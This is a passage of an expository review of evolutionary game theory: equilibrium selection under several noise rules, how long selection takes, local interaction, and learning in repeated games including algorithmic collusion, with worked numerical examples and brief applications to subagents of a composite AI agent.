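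To see why, suppose the players form a ring and each plays Game B only with the neighbours on either side. Someone with one Up neighbour and one Down neighbour does better with Down, which earns 3 on average instead of 2.5. If two adjacent players choose Down by mistake, Down can therefore spread around the whole ring. Up gains a new player only where both neighbours already play it, so reaching All Up from All Down takes mistakes by at least half the ring. Even if mistakes have probability ε¹⁰ at All Up and ε at All Down, leaving All Up has a resistance of at most 20. With more than 40 players, reaching All Up has a resistance above 20.

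### Logit choice and potential functions

Logit choice makes costlier mistakes exponentially rarer. A player chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), where β measures how closely choices follow payoffs. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip, and as β grows it approaches a best response. A strategy that pays d less than the alternative has probability

1/(1 + exp(βd)).

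In Game B at β = 5, a player chooses Down against Up with a probability of about 0.7%, and Up against Down, which lowers the payoff by twice as much, with a probability of about 0.005%. If we write ε for exp(−β), a mistake that lowers the payoff by d has a probability of roughly ε^d when β is large. So logit choice is an example of the case Bergin and Lipman considered, in which mistake rates shrink at different speeds, but here the payoffs determine the speeds.

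Blume traces versions of this rule in psychology and economics back to 1927. One way to derive it is to assume that random disturbances are added to the payoffs and that players choose the strategy with the highest resulting payoff. Disturbances with a double exponential distribution give exactly the logit formula.

Its long-run shares are easy to calculate when the game has a potential function P. This is a single function of all players' choices, and when one player alone changes strategy, P changes by exactly that player's gain. For Game B, P can be 2 at Down/Down, 1 at Up/Up and 0 when the players choose differently. Someone playing Down against Up gains 5 − 4 = 1 by switching to Up, and P rises from 0 to 1. Someone playing Up against Down gains 2 by switching to Down, and P rises from 0 to 2. In any symmetric two-strategy game, P can be a − c at Up/Up, d − b at Down/Down and 0 elsewhere.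 In a coordination game, P is therefore highest at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Suppose that in each period one player, picked at random, reconsiders using logit choice. Let s and t be two states that differ only in player i's choice. With n players, the probability of moving from s to t is

(1/n) × exp(βuᵢ(t)) / [exp(βuᵢ(s)) + exp(βuᵢ(t))],

where uᵢ is player i's payoff. The probability of moving back has the same denominator, with exp(βuᵢ(s)) on top. Dividing the first by the second leaves exp(β[uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s)]), and by the definition of a potential this equals exp(β[P(t) − P(s)]).

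Now suppose the share of time at each state is proportional to exp(βP). State t then has exp(β[P(t) − P(s)]) times the share of state s, and the process leaves s for t that many times more readily than it returns. These two effects cancel, so moves from s to t are exactly as frequent as moves from t to s. This is true of every such pair of states, so the shares never change, and they must be the stationary distribution:

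share of state s = exp(βP(s)) / (the sum of exp(βP) over all states).

Blume shows that the flows between each pair of states balance in this way only if the game has a potential. In other games, the total flow out of each state still equals the total flow into it, but the flow can circulate around loops, and there is generally no such simple formula.

| State of two-player Game B | Total payoff | P | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 5 |
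| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Down/Down | 4 | 2 | 61% | 99.3% |
| Up/Up | 10 | 1 | 22% | 0.7% |
| Up/Down and Down/Up together | 4 | 0 | 17% | 0.01% |

The pair spends most of its time at Down/Down even though Up/Up has two and a half times the total payoff. When a player at Up/Up switches to Down, that player loses 1 and the partner loses 5. The potential P falls by only 1, because it reflects only the change in the mover's own payoff. Over the long run the pair looks like a single noisy maximizer of P, which is neither player's payoff nor their sum.

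Blume extends the result to any network in which players play the same game with each of their neighbours. The network's potential is the sum of P over its links. If each player's payoff is the total from their links, the potential is highest when everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy, whatever the shape of the network. Larger groups also favour the risk-dominant convention more strongly. Two players spend exp(β) times as long in Down/Down as in Up/Up. Ten players who all play each other have 45 links, so they spend exp(45β) times as long in All Down as in All Up.

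### Results that hold across noise rules

Equal mistake rates and logit choice agree on Game B. To see how far this agreement extends, Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, describes each noise rule by a cost function c. When the noise level η is small, the probability of switching to a strategy whose payoff is lower by d is roughly exp(−c(d)/η). The cost must be zero when the switch is an improvement and positive when it is a mistake, and it must never fall as d increases. For mistakes, c(d) is 1 with equal mistake rates, d with logit choice, and d²/4 with probit choice, in which the random disturbances to payoffs follow a normal distribution.

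Players in this model switch one at a time, so leaving a convention takes a chain of mistakes. We can measure how hard it is to leave by adding up how unlikely each mistake is on the way to the tipping share. In a large population, this total is proportional to an area. With equal mistake rates, it depends only on the width of the basin. With logit choice, it also depends on the basin's depth, meaning the payoff a player loses by making a mistake at each point. Probit choice gives depth more weight than logit does. In Game B, the advantage of Up over Down is 3x − 2, which rises linearly from −2 when nobody plays Up to 1 when everyone does.

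| Noise rule in Game B | Cost of leaving All Down compared with leaving All Up |
| --- | --- |
| Equal mistake rates | 2 times |
| Logit choice | 4 times |
| Probit choice | 8 times |

All three select All Down, because when payoffs are linear the wider basin is also the deeper one. Average payoffs are linear in the population shares whenever players meet in random pairs, so in a large population the risk-dominant equilibrium of a coordination game is selected under every noise rule that meets these conditions. Blume proved this in 2003, and Sandholm gives a shorter proof.

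Payoffs may not be linear in other settings, such as road traffic, where congestion may set in suddenly. Sandholm considers a game in which Down pays 1 more than Up when fewer than two-thirds of the population play Up, and Up pays k more than Down otherwise. The basin of All Down is twice as wide as that of All Up, so equal mistake rates select All Down however large k is. Logit choice selects All Up when k exceeds 2, and probit choice does so when k exceeds √2 (about 1.41). At k = 1.7, therefore, probit choice selects All Up while the other two rules select All Down. In another example, which is not a coordination game, the three rules select three different states.

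Sandholm identifies exactly when the choice of noise rule cannot matter. A strategy is stochastically dominant if, for every a ≥ 0, the range of population shares where it beats the alternative by more than a is at least as large as the range where the alternative beats it by more than a. Risk dominance requires this only at a = 0. In a coordination game, everyone playing a given strategy is stochastically stable under every one of these noise rules if and only if that strategy is stochastically dominant. Both strategies can tie as winners, but if the dominant strategy is also strictly risk-dominant, it is the only winner. In the traffic-like game above, Down is stochastically dominant when k is at most 1. For larger k, neither strategy is, and each is selected under at least one of these rules.

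For a composite agent whose many subagents interact in pairs, this means that knowing the payoffs may be enough to predict which equilibrium persists in the long run. If the payoffs jump when some critical number of subagents cooperate, we would probably also need to know how each subagent's chance of making a mistake depends on the payoff it would lose.

In the models so far, everyone follows the same rule. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) allows people in the same population to follow different rules, using a condition that Peski introduced in 2010. The condition compares pairs of situations in which everyone who plays B in the first plays A in the second. The process is asymmetric towards A if, for every such pair, moves towards B in the first situation are never of a higher order of likelihood than the corresponding moves towards A in the second. Peski proved that All A is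 then stochastically stable.

Newton proves that if several rules all have this property, All A remains stochastically stable even when a player alternates between them or different players follow different ones, and whether players revise together or separately. Researchers can therefore check each type of player separately, without finding basins or trees for the whole population. For players whose total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from pairwise coordination games on any network, the conditions to check depend on the kind of rule.

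| Kind of rule | What A must satisfy | Game A | Game B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy best response to one's own payoffs | Risk-dominant | Up | Down |
| Choice that also weighs other players' gains and losses | Risk-dominant, and better for a partner who flips a coin | Up | Neither |
| Copying whichever strategy has the single highest payoff | At least as good in coordination and in the worst case | Up | Neither |

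In Game A, any mixture of these players keeps All Up stochastically stable. In Game B, Down is risk-dominant, but a partner who flips a coin earns an average of 4.5 against Up and 1 against Down, so the condition fails for players who care about others. It also fails for those who copy success, because Up has the higher payoff when players coordinate but Down has the higher worst-case payoff. The theorem then does not apply, and adding a few altruists or imitators could change the winner. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* supports this possibility with certain games in which a combination of two learning rules almost always reaches an equilibrium that neither rule alone would find, and in which even an arbitrarily small chance of using a second rule can change which equilibrium the population reaches.

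### Imitation, messages and agreements

Imitation can reverse the usual prediction. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, assume that people meet in random pairs and then adjust according to the average payoff each strategy actually earned, whereas in the 1993 model of Mailath and colleagues they respond to what each strategy would earn on average over all possible meetings. This change is enough to select the payoff-dominant equilibrium in symmetric two-strategy coordination games, and the population reaches it fairly quickly.

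Suppose 100 people play Game B, each meeting one partner per period, and everyone plays Down. Two of them choose Up by mistake and happen to meet each other. They earn 5 while everybody else earns 2, so the others copy them. This meeting may be unlikely, but its probability does not shrink as mistakes become rarer, so leaving All Down has a resistance of only 2. Leaving All Up takes 17 mistakes. If 16 people choose Down by mistake and all meet Up players, they earn 4 each, but the remaining Up players still average about 4.05. With 17 such mistakes, the Up average falls below 4. If people instead chose best responses to the whole population, leaving All Down would take about 67 mistakes and leaving All Up about 34.

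Imitation also makes predictions more sensitive to the order in which we take the limits. Sandholm shows that for noisy best responses in two-strategy games, it doesn't matter whether the noise vanishes first or the population becomes large first. He notes that Binmore and Samuelson had found that the order can matter with imitation and mutation. When a game's only symmetric equilibrium is a mixture of strategies, taking the mutation rate to zero first leads to everyone playing the same strategy, while letting the population grow first can lead to the mixture.

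Messages before play can also help a population escape a bad convention. Suppose players of Game B can send one of two signals, and everyone sends the first and plays Down. A mutant sends the second signal, plays Up with anyone who also sends it, and plays Down with everyone else. As long as the others answer the new signal with Down, the mutant earns 2 from them, the same as they earn from each other. Two such mutants are enough for the escape in a population of any size, because they earn 5 when they meet and so do better than everyone else, and learning then spreads their strategy.

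This does not work in reverse, because at All Up everyone already earns 5 and no new signal can bring more. The mechanism also requires an unused signal. If many players already send the second signal and play Down, mutants who meet them will earn 0. Aumann's objection that promises carry no information concerned players who reason about each other's motives, but here a mutation ties the signal to the action, and the combination spreads because it earns more.

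Players who can make agreements can leave a worse equilibrium more directly. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton, 2008) adds occasional joint changes of strategy that leave every member of the group at least as well off, and assumes that these are far more common than harmful mistakes by individuals. In Game B, two players at Down/Down can switch to Up together and raise their payoffs from 2 to 5. At Up/Up, they have nothing to gain from another agreement. In two-player, two-strategy games with two strict equilibria, an equilibrium that is better for both players wins. If neither is better for both, the risk-dominant one wins.

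Agreements must be fairly common to have this effect. Suppose individual mistakes have probability ε, joint changes have probability ε^λ, and players learn by sampling past plays. Moving from Up to Down takes mistakes in a third of the sample, while moving from Down to Up takes joint changes in two-thirds of it, so Up wins only if λ is below one half. With ε = 0.01, joint changes would need a probability of more than about 0.1, ten times the probability of a single mistake.

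With three players, agreements can even make everyone worse off. In one of Newton's examples, all three earn 4 at one equilibrium. Two of them can agree on a change that gives them 5 each and leaves the third with nothing. The third player then switches to a best response, and all three earn 3. They can return to the first equilibrium only if all three move together. Since agreements among three are much rarer than agreements among two, the outcome in which each earns 3 persists in the long run.

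### Attitudes to risk

The noise rule can stay the same while players evaluate uncertain payoffs differently. Mohammadi and colleagues replace the average of an uncertain payoff R with

(1/θ) log E[exp(θR)],

where E denotes an average over the possible partners. When θ is positive, high payoffs get extra weight and the player is risk-seeking. When θ is negative, low payoffs get extra weight and the player is risk-averse. As θ approaches zero the formula becomes the ordinary average. The share of Up players at which both strategies are equally attractive is now

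x* = (exp(θd) − exp(θb)) / (exp(θa) − exp(θc) + exp(θd) − exp(θb)).

| Attitude to risk θ in Game B | Tipping share x* | Selected with equal mistake rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 (risk-averse) | 92% | All Down |
| 0 (neutral) | 67% | All Down |
| 0.5 (risk-seeking) | 26% | All Up |

The winner changes at θ ≈ 0.2, where the tipping share is one half. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such crossing whenever one equilibrium is payoff-dominant and the other is maximin, meaning that its strategy has the better worst case. In a sufficiently large population, players select the payoff-dominant equilibrium when θ is above the crossing and the maximin one when θ is below it. This holds for both equal mistake rates and logit choice, though the crossing may be at a different θ under each.

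Risk aversion can also overturn risk dominance. In the game with payoffs 10, 0, 7 and 2, Up is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, but Down has the higher minimum payoff. With equal mistake rates, a large population switches to All Down once θ falls below about −0.05. In Game A, coordinating on Up gives the higher payoff, and Up's minimum payoff is no lower than Down's, so All Up wins at every θ in a sufficiently large population.

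## Theory: how long selection takes

Stochastic stability describes how a population divides its time over an unlimited period, which may be of little help in predicting where it will be on a particular date. For example, the club leaves its first café with probability 0.1 each week and its second with probability 0.3. The probability that it is at the first café after t weeks depends on where it started, and the forecasts for the two starting points differ by (1 − 0.1 − 0.3)ᵗ, or 0.6ᵗ. If both probabilities of leaving were a hundred times smaller, the long-run shares would not change, but the forecasts would differ by 0.996ᵗ. They would be 96 percentage points apart after ten weeks and would take 22 years to come within one point of each other.

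The waiting time is the expected number of periods before a population leaves an equilibrium. Sandholm calculates it for 200 people who play Game A at a mutation rate of 0.1 and start at All Down, the worse equilibrium. The same calculation gives the figures for smaller populations.

| Players | Average wait to leave All Down | Chance of not having left after 1,000 periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 78 periods | Under 0.001% |
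| 20 | 420 periods | 9% |
| 40 | 54,000 periods | 98% |
| 200 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ periods | Practically 100% |

With 40 players, the population spends practically none of its time at All Down in the long run, yet if it starts there, it will almost certainly still be there after 1,000 periods. With 200 players and one period per second, it would take about 200 billion years on average to leave.

The waits grow so fast because more than a third of the players have to mutate in the same period. Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, use a standard result on such coincidences. When s is larger than the mutation rate ε, the chance that at least a share s of N players mutate together shrinks roughly like ρᴺ, where

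ρ = (ε/s)ˢ × ((1 − ε)/(1 − s))¹⁻ˢ.

For leaving All Down in Game A, s is 1/3 and ρ is about 0.82, so each additional player lengthens the wait by about 22%. For leaving All Up, s is 2/3 and each additional player multiplies the wait by about 2.5. A larger population therefore makes selection both sharper and slower, as do rarer mutations. In the dormitory of ten students, reducing the mutation rate from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens the wait at All Down from 78 periods to about 500,000.

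Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, suggest clearer names for these horizons. In their terms, a population reaches an equilibrium determined by its starting point in the long run. In the "ultralong run", random shocks move it between equilibria often enough that the starting point no longer matters. The 1993 papers use "long run" to mean this ultralong run.

### Growing populations

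So far the number of players has been fixed. Sandholm and Pauzner let it grow, as when a new technology starts with a few users and spreads. Each period, players switch to a best response after any mutations, and newcomers choose a best response too.

Suppose that Game A's population grows extremely slowly, reaching k ln t after t periods. At a mutation rate of 0.1, the chance of leaving All Down in period t is then roughly ρ^(k ln t), which equals t^(−0.20k). The sum of these chances over all future periods is finite only if 0.20k is greater than 1, which requires k to be more than about 5. In that case, escapes from All Down eventually stop. For All Up the exponent is −0.93k, so escapes eventually stop if k is more than about 1.07.

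| Population growth in Game A, ε = 0.1 | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Unlimited, but slower than 1.07 ln t | The population keeps switching conventions, but the chance of finding it at All Up approaches one |
| Between 1.07 ln t and 4.97 ln t | It settles at All Up for good |
| Faster than 4.97 ln t | It settles for good at either All Up or All Down |

Very slow population growth strengthens the original result, because All Up takes over even though mutations never become rarer. But almost any real growth is faster than this. A population whose size is 4.97 ln t after t periods would have 69 members after a million periods and 103 after a billion.

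Sandholm and Pauzner also prove that if the population grows at least logarithmically, the chance that it never leaves the basin it started in approaches one as mutations become rarer. The first convention can then last forever, even if it is worse for everyone, so the prediction about long-run shares fails. This is a stronger objection than slowness, since in a fixed population the prediction is correct but may take too long to matter.

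Mistakes that become rarer with experience can have the same effect in a fixed population. Leaving All Down in the dormitory takes four mutations, so if the mutation rate in period t is δ, the chance of leaving is roughly proportional to δ⁴. If δ falls faster than t^(−1/4), these chances add up to a finite total and the students may stay with the worse computer system forever. Leaving All Up takes seven mutations, so if δ falls more slowly than t^(−1/4) but faster than t^(−1/7), the students end up with the better system for good.

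In Young's adaptive play, the number of mistakes needed to change the convention depends on the size of the sample, so selection takes longer with a larger sample but is unaffected by population growth.

### Neighbours on a ring

In the models above, anyone can meet anyone. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) agreed that history largely determines play in large populations of this kind, then studied people who meet only their neighbours.

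On the ring that played Game B, two adjacent mistakes could spread the risk-dominant strategy to everyone, while reversing the spread took mistakes by at least half the players. This spread, called contagion, is fast. In Sandholm's example, twelve players on a ring start at All Down in Game A. After two adjacent players mutate to Up, the number of Up players grows by two each period, so all twelve play Up after five periods.

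A ring of 200 players has 200 adjacent pairs. At a mutation rate of 0.01, each pair has a 0.0001 chance of mutating together in a given period, so the first such pair appears within about 50 periods on average. Up then takes 99 periods to spread around the ring. If the same 200 players met at random, the average wait would be about 10⁸⁰ periods. On a much larger ring, pairs would appear in many places and spread at the same time, so the wait would not keep growing with the population.

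Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, shows that a single mutation can start the spread if people do not all reconsider in every period. A neighbour of the mutant may switch to Up before the mutant switches back, so that the two form a pair. If people meet k neighbours on each side instead of one, k adjacent mutants are enough. As mutations become rare, the wait is at most of order 1/εᵏ. This bound does not depend on the population size, but the wait can still be long if neighbourhoods are large. Sandholm and Pauzner expect local interaction to keep favouring the risk-dominant convention in a growing population, provided neighbourhoods stay the same size.

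Fast selection under local interaction supports the predictions for populations that meet at random only if both kinds of interaction select the same equilibrium. In symmetric two-strategy games, both select the risk-dominant equilibrium, so local interaction only makes selection faster. With three strategies, local interaction can select a different equilibrium. In the game with Red, Green and Blue, All Green is stochastically stable when everyone meets at random, even though Blue risk-dominates each of the others in pairwise comparison. On a ring, a player with one Green and one Blue neighbour earns 6.5 on average from Blue and 6 from Green. A single Blue mutant can therefore convert a ring of Green players, while a single mutation cannot permanently dislodge All Blue. Weidenholzer shows that All Blue is selected on a sufficiently large ring.

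Adding an option can also change the outcome. Sandholm describes a variant of a model by Goyal and Janssen in which people can pay a fee to play Both, like learning a second language. A person playing Both matches whatever strategy the other player uses, and two people playing Both coordinate on Up. In Game B, a player between an Up neighbour and a Down neighbour earns 3 from Down, 2.5 from Up and 3.5 minus the fee from Both, so Both is the best choice if the fee is below 0.5. Once a player's two neighbours each play Up or Both, that player can coordinate with them by playing Up without paying the fee, so the payoff-dominant convention can spread. This convention also prevails when everyone meets at random, but again only after an extremely long time.

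### Moving in small steps

In 2000, Ellison gave a general bound on these waits. A convention's coradius is the number of mutations needed to reach its basin from the hardest starting point. The expected wait to reach the convention is at most of order 1/ε raised to the power of its coradius. For All Up in Game A, the coradius is about a third of the population when players meet at random, but only one mutation on a ring with inertia.

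This bound can be far too high if the path has stable stopping points. Suppose a town pays in coins, and moving from coins to banknotes takes three mutations and moving from banknotes to cards takes another three. Going directly from coins to cards would take six. At a mutation rate of 0.01, six simultaneous mutations would take something like a trillion periods. But the town can stop at banknotes and wait there for the next three mutations, so it needs only two waits of roughly a million periods each.

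Ellison's modified coradius takes account of this by subtracting the radius of each intermediate convention, which is the number of mutations needed to leave it. If leaving banknotes takes three mutations, the modified cost of the route is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. If a single mutation is enough to send the town back to coins, the modified cost is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. The wait is then of order ten billion periods, because the town nearly always returns to coins before it can move on from banknotes.

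### Noise that is not tiny

The wait can also be shorter when mistakes are not extremely rare. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, show that even a population in which anyone can meet anyone can then reach the stochastically stable equilibrium quickly, with waits comparable to those under local interaction.

Logit choice in Game A shows how this can happen. When a share x of the population plays Up, Up pays 3x − 1 more than Down, so a player who reconsiders chooses Up with probability

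1/(1 + exp(−β(3x − 1))).

In a large population, x rises on average whenever this probability is greater than x. At β = 5, a population that starts at All Down settles with fewer than 1% playing Up. Leaving that state would take an unlikely run of mistakes, and the wait grows exponentially with the number of players.

At β = 3, a player at All Down chooses Up by mistake about 4.7% of the time. As more people play Up, choosing Up loses less payoff, so these mistakes become more common. The probability of choosing Up stays above the share of the population playing Up until that share reaches 99.7%, so the population can leave All Down without an unlikely run of mistakes. In a large population that starts at All Down, 90% will play Up after players have reconsidered about 18 times each on average. An unlikely run of mistakes becomes necessary when β rises above about 3.1, which corresponds to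 a mistake rate of about 4.3% at All Down.

Game A leaves a comfortable margin because it favours Up quite strongly. If the two conventions were almost equally risky, noise strong enough to remove one of the resting points would leave the population fairly close to an even mixture. Fast selection of a clear winner therefore depends on both enough noise and a sizable difference between the two basins.

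Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof give general conditions under which a population reaches a set of states quickly and leaves it slowly, however large the population is. Their method uses a Lyapunov function as a measure of progress. If this measure rises on average by at least some fixed amount from every state outside the target set, the time to reach the target stays bounded as the population grows. In the example with β = 3, the share playing Up is such a measure. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Rodríguez (2022), in *Fast and Scalable Global Convergence in Single-Optimum Decentralized Coordination Problems*, proved that adding some noise to a simple rule based on experienced payoffs can produce efficient coordination quickly.

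However, noise in learning can affect which equilibrium is selected as well as how long selection takes. Binmore and Samuelson's players abandon a strategy when their payoff, plus a random shock, falls below the level they hope for. They then usually copy someone chosen at random. One mutation is enough to introduce the other strategy, and noisy learning can then move the population to the other equilibrium, so when mutations are rare, selection takes much less time than in the 1993 models. This process sometimes selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium even when risk dominance favours the other one.

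### Payoffs that change over time

The players in the models so far respond only to current or past behavior. In *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World*, Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner (2001) instead assume that players are fully rational and look ahead, that payoffs drift at random, and that each player can change strategy only at random moments. In one example, Up yields 3 + B against Up and 2 + B against Down, where B changes over time, while Down yields 0 against Up and 4 against Down.

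If B stayed fixed between −3 and 2, both All Up and All Down would be equilibria. But B might eventually rise so high that Up is best whatever others do. When B is just below that level, players already choose Up because they know B may soon cross it while they are unable to switch. As in van Damme and Carlsson's argument, the region where players choose Up then extends step by step, and so does the region for Down at the other end.

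The two regions meet at B = −0.5, where risk dominance changes from Down to Up. To see why, consider a player deciding at the boundary when a share x of the population plays Up. About half of this player's future opponents will have chosen already, and x of them play Up. The other half will choose later. From the boundary, the population will soon tip towards Up or Down, and the chance of each is proportional to how quickly the population can move that way. Only Down players can switch to Up, so the chance of tipping towards Up is 1 − x. The expected share of opponents playing Up is therefore

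½x + ½(1 − x) = ½,

whatever x is. The player acts as if the opponent were flipping a coin, which is exactly the test for risk dominance. As opportunities to switch become more frequent, the whole population follows the risk-dominant strategy almost immediately whenever B crosses −0.5.

History matters again if opportunities to switch remain infrequent and players are impatient. On average, players meet opponents who have already chosen before they meet those who choose later, so impatient players give more weight to current behavior. Suppose that B changes very slowly and that players discount future payoffs at the same rate as opportunities to switch arrive. In the example, the population's current behavior then determines the outcome when B is between about −1.33 and 0.33, a range a third as wide as with fixed payoffs.

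I think this result is less relevant to simple learners, since it requires players to follow a long chain of reasoning about what others will do. Simple learners may still select quickly if there are only a few of them. Two subagents playing Game B with logit choice at β = 5 leave Up/Up after about 300 choices on average and Down/Down after about 44,000. With hundreds of subagents that all affect each other, we would usually need to know the training history to predict which equilibrium they play, unless the noise were fairly large. How many such choices fit into a training run depends on how quickly gradient training converges.

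The table below covers symmetric two-strategy coordination games with simple learners and a clearly risk-dominant equilibrium. Noise is "small" if both conventions remain resting points and "large" if only the risk-dominant one does.

| Interaction | Noise | Population | What predicts the outcome within a realistic time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global | Small, but not tiny | Fixed at about ten | Payoffs |
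| Global | Small | Fixed at hundreds or more | History |
| Global | Small | Growing at an ordinary rate | History |
| Global | Large | Fixed or growing | Payoffs |
| Local, with few neighbours | Small, but not tiny | Fixed | Payoffs |
| Local, with few neighbours | Small, but not tiny | Growing, with neighbourhoods of fixed size | Probably payoffs |

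## Models and simulations: learning in repeated games

In the models so far, players respond to how others behave but never reward or punish a particular partner. Players who meet repeatedly can do this, and it creates equilibria that a single meeting does not have.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players meet only once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Now suppose the same two players keep meeting, and each values a payoff one round later at δ times its value today. The discount factor δ can also stand for the probability that another round takes place.

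One strategy, grim trigger, is to cooperate until anyone defects and then defect forever. If both players use it and δ is high enough, a player who defects gains less now than they lose in later cooperation. The threat is credible because defecting is the best response to a partner who will defect anyway. Economists call an agreement a relational contract when the value of future dealings, rather than a court, sustains it. For example, a supplier may keep up the quality of its parts to keep getting orders, even if no court could measure that quality.

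Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trace this kind of enforcement to the economists Friedman and Abreu. Friedman's players use trigger strategies like the one above. In Abreu's more general schemes, a player who fails to carry out a punishment sets off a new one, so players have an incentive to punish as well as to cooperate.

### The folk theorem

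According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, any average payoffs they can produce together can be sustained in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure at least 1 by defecting, so every achievable pair of average payoffs with both above 1 qualifies.

Both players could cooperate in every round and average 3, or cooperate in only one round out of ten and average 1.2. Or one player could defect in every third round while the other always cooperates, for averages of 3.33 and 2. The exploited player accepts this because refusing would lead to permanent defection and an average of 1. There are infinitely many such arrangements, and players can enforce any of them with grim trigger by treating a departure from the agreed pattern as a defection.

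Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, notes that the folk theorem allows both competitive and collusive outcomes when firms set prices repeatedly, and that learning algorithms can be seen as a way of selecting between them. The same would apply to a composite agent, one made up of subagents. Subagents that remember each other's past actions could keep a bargain without a central controller, but it would be hard to predict which bargain from their payoffs alone.

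### When cooperation is risk-dominant

To apply the earlier theory, suppose players meeting a new partner choose either grim trigger or always defecting, and keep that strategy for the whole match. The table gives average payoffs per round, with later rounds discounted.

| Own strategy | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grim trigger | 3 | δ |
| Always defect | 4 − 3δ | 1 |

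A defector who meets grim trigger gets 4 once and 1 from then on, for a discounted average of 4 − 3δ. The partner gets 0 once and then 1, which averages δ. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so it is an equilibrium if 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, or δ ≥ 1/3. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every δ.

A player who deviates alone loses 3δ − 1 at the cooperative equilibrium and 1 − δ at the defecting one. Cooperation is risk-dominant if the first loss is larger, which is true when δ is above 1/2. Grim trigger earns more than defection once the share of players using it exceeds (1 − δ)/(2δ).

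| Discount factor δ | Average number of rounds, if δ is the chance of another | Tipping share | Risk-dominant strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 75% | Always defect |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | Neither |
| 0.75 | 4 | 17% | Grim trigger |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% | Grim trigger |

When δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a large population with equal mistake rates would spend nearly all its time defecting. The gap exists because the equilibrium condition does not depend on a cooperator's first-round payoff against a defector, while risk dominance does. If that payoff were −2 instead of 0, cooperation would still be an equilibrium from 1/3, but it would be risk-dominant only above 2/3.

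This comparison leaves out all other strategies and mistakes made during a match. If players remember only the previous round, grim trigger means cooperating only after mutual cooperation. If each player also makes a mistake in 5% of rounds, two grim-trigger players both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds, because once cooperation breaks down, it cannot resume until both make a mistake in the same round.

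Players do much better with win-stay, lose-shift, which means cooperating if both made the same choice last time and defecting otherwise. After a single mistake they both defect once and then go back to cooperating, so both cooperate in about 82% of rounds. But this milder punishment deters only more patient players. A player who defects gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so δ must be at least 1/2.

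### Learners who explore less when they are doing well

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, describe a learning process for one-shot games that selects equilibria on a different basis. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, extend the process to repeated games and to Markov games, in which players' actions also affect the situation they face next. The process runs in long periods called epochs.

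1. Play: each player holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays a slightly noisy best response to it throughout the epoch.
2. Test: at the end of the epoch, each player may check this belief against what the others did, or against noisy signals of it.
3. Resample: a player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random.
4. Explore: a player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V). Here V is the payoff the player expects, f is an increasing function and ξ is a number between 0 and 1.

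Wrong beliefs soon fail the test, so the process settles where everyone's beliefs are roughly right. Since everyone also plays a near-best response to those beliefs, these resting points are approximate Nash equilibria. Because ξ is below 1, players explore less when they expect higher payoffs.

In Game B, let f(V) = V and ξ = 0.1. A player at Up/Up expects a payoff of about 5 and explores after one passed test in 100,000, while a player at Down/Down expects about 2 and explores after one in 100. Up/Up is therefore much harder to leave, so learning selects it, whereas equal mistake rates and logit choice both select Down/Down. Bergin and Lipman showed that mistake rates that vary between states can select any equilibrium. Here the rates vary because dissatisfied players explore more.

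With more players and more equilibria, the process selects the equilibrium whose worst-off player has the highest payoff. An equilibrium lasts until somebody explores, and the player with the lowest payoff is the most likely to do so. One player's exploration can be enough to make the others' beliefs fail their tests too. Everyone then draws new beliefs, and play can move to any equilibrium. The resistance of leaving an equilibrium is therefore the lowest f(V) among its players, whichever equilibrium follows.

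By the tree method, an equilibrium's stochastic potential is then the sum of the exit resistances of all the other equilibria. The equilibrium with the highest exit resistance therefore has the lowest potential, and it is the one whose worst-off player gets the highest payoff.

Players can use different functions f. In a game with three equilibria, for example, we can compare what happens when both players use f(V) = V with what happens when Player 2 uses f(V) = V/4 instead.

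| Payoffs to Players 1 and 2 | Exit cost, same rule | Exit cost, Player 2 uses V/4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 6 | 2 | 1.5 |

When both players use the same rule, learning selects the equal split. When Player 2 is harder to satisfy, learning selects Player 2's favourite equilibrium. Yang and Wu show that learning selects a player's favourite whenever that player's transformed payoff f(V) is the lowest at every equilibrium. If the subagents of a composite agent learned this way, we would need to know both their payoffs and how each one explores to predict which arrangement persists.

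### Memory and collusion

Wang and Wu also prove that longer memory never lowers the value of the worst-off player, as measured by f, if the other learning settings stay the same. Players who remember more rounds can ignore the oldest ones, so every equilibrium available with a shorter memory remains available, and any additional equilibria cannot lower the maximum.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players without memory can only settle on mutual defection, which gives each player a payoff of 1. Players who remember one round can use grim trigger and average a payoff of 3 if δ is above 1/3. If the theorem's assumptions hold, this learning process would select cooperation even when δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, where equal mistake rates select defection.

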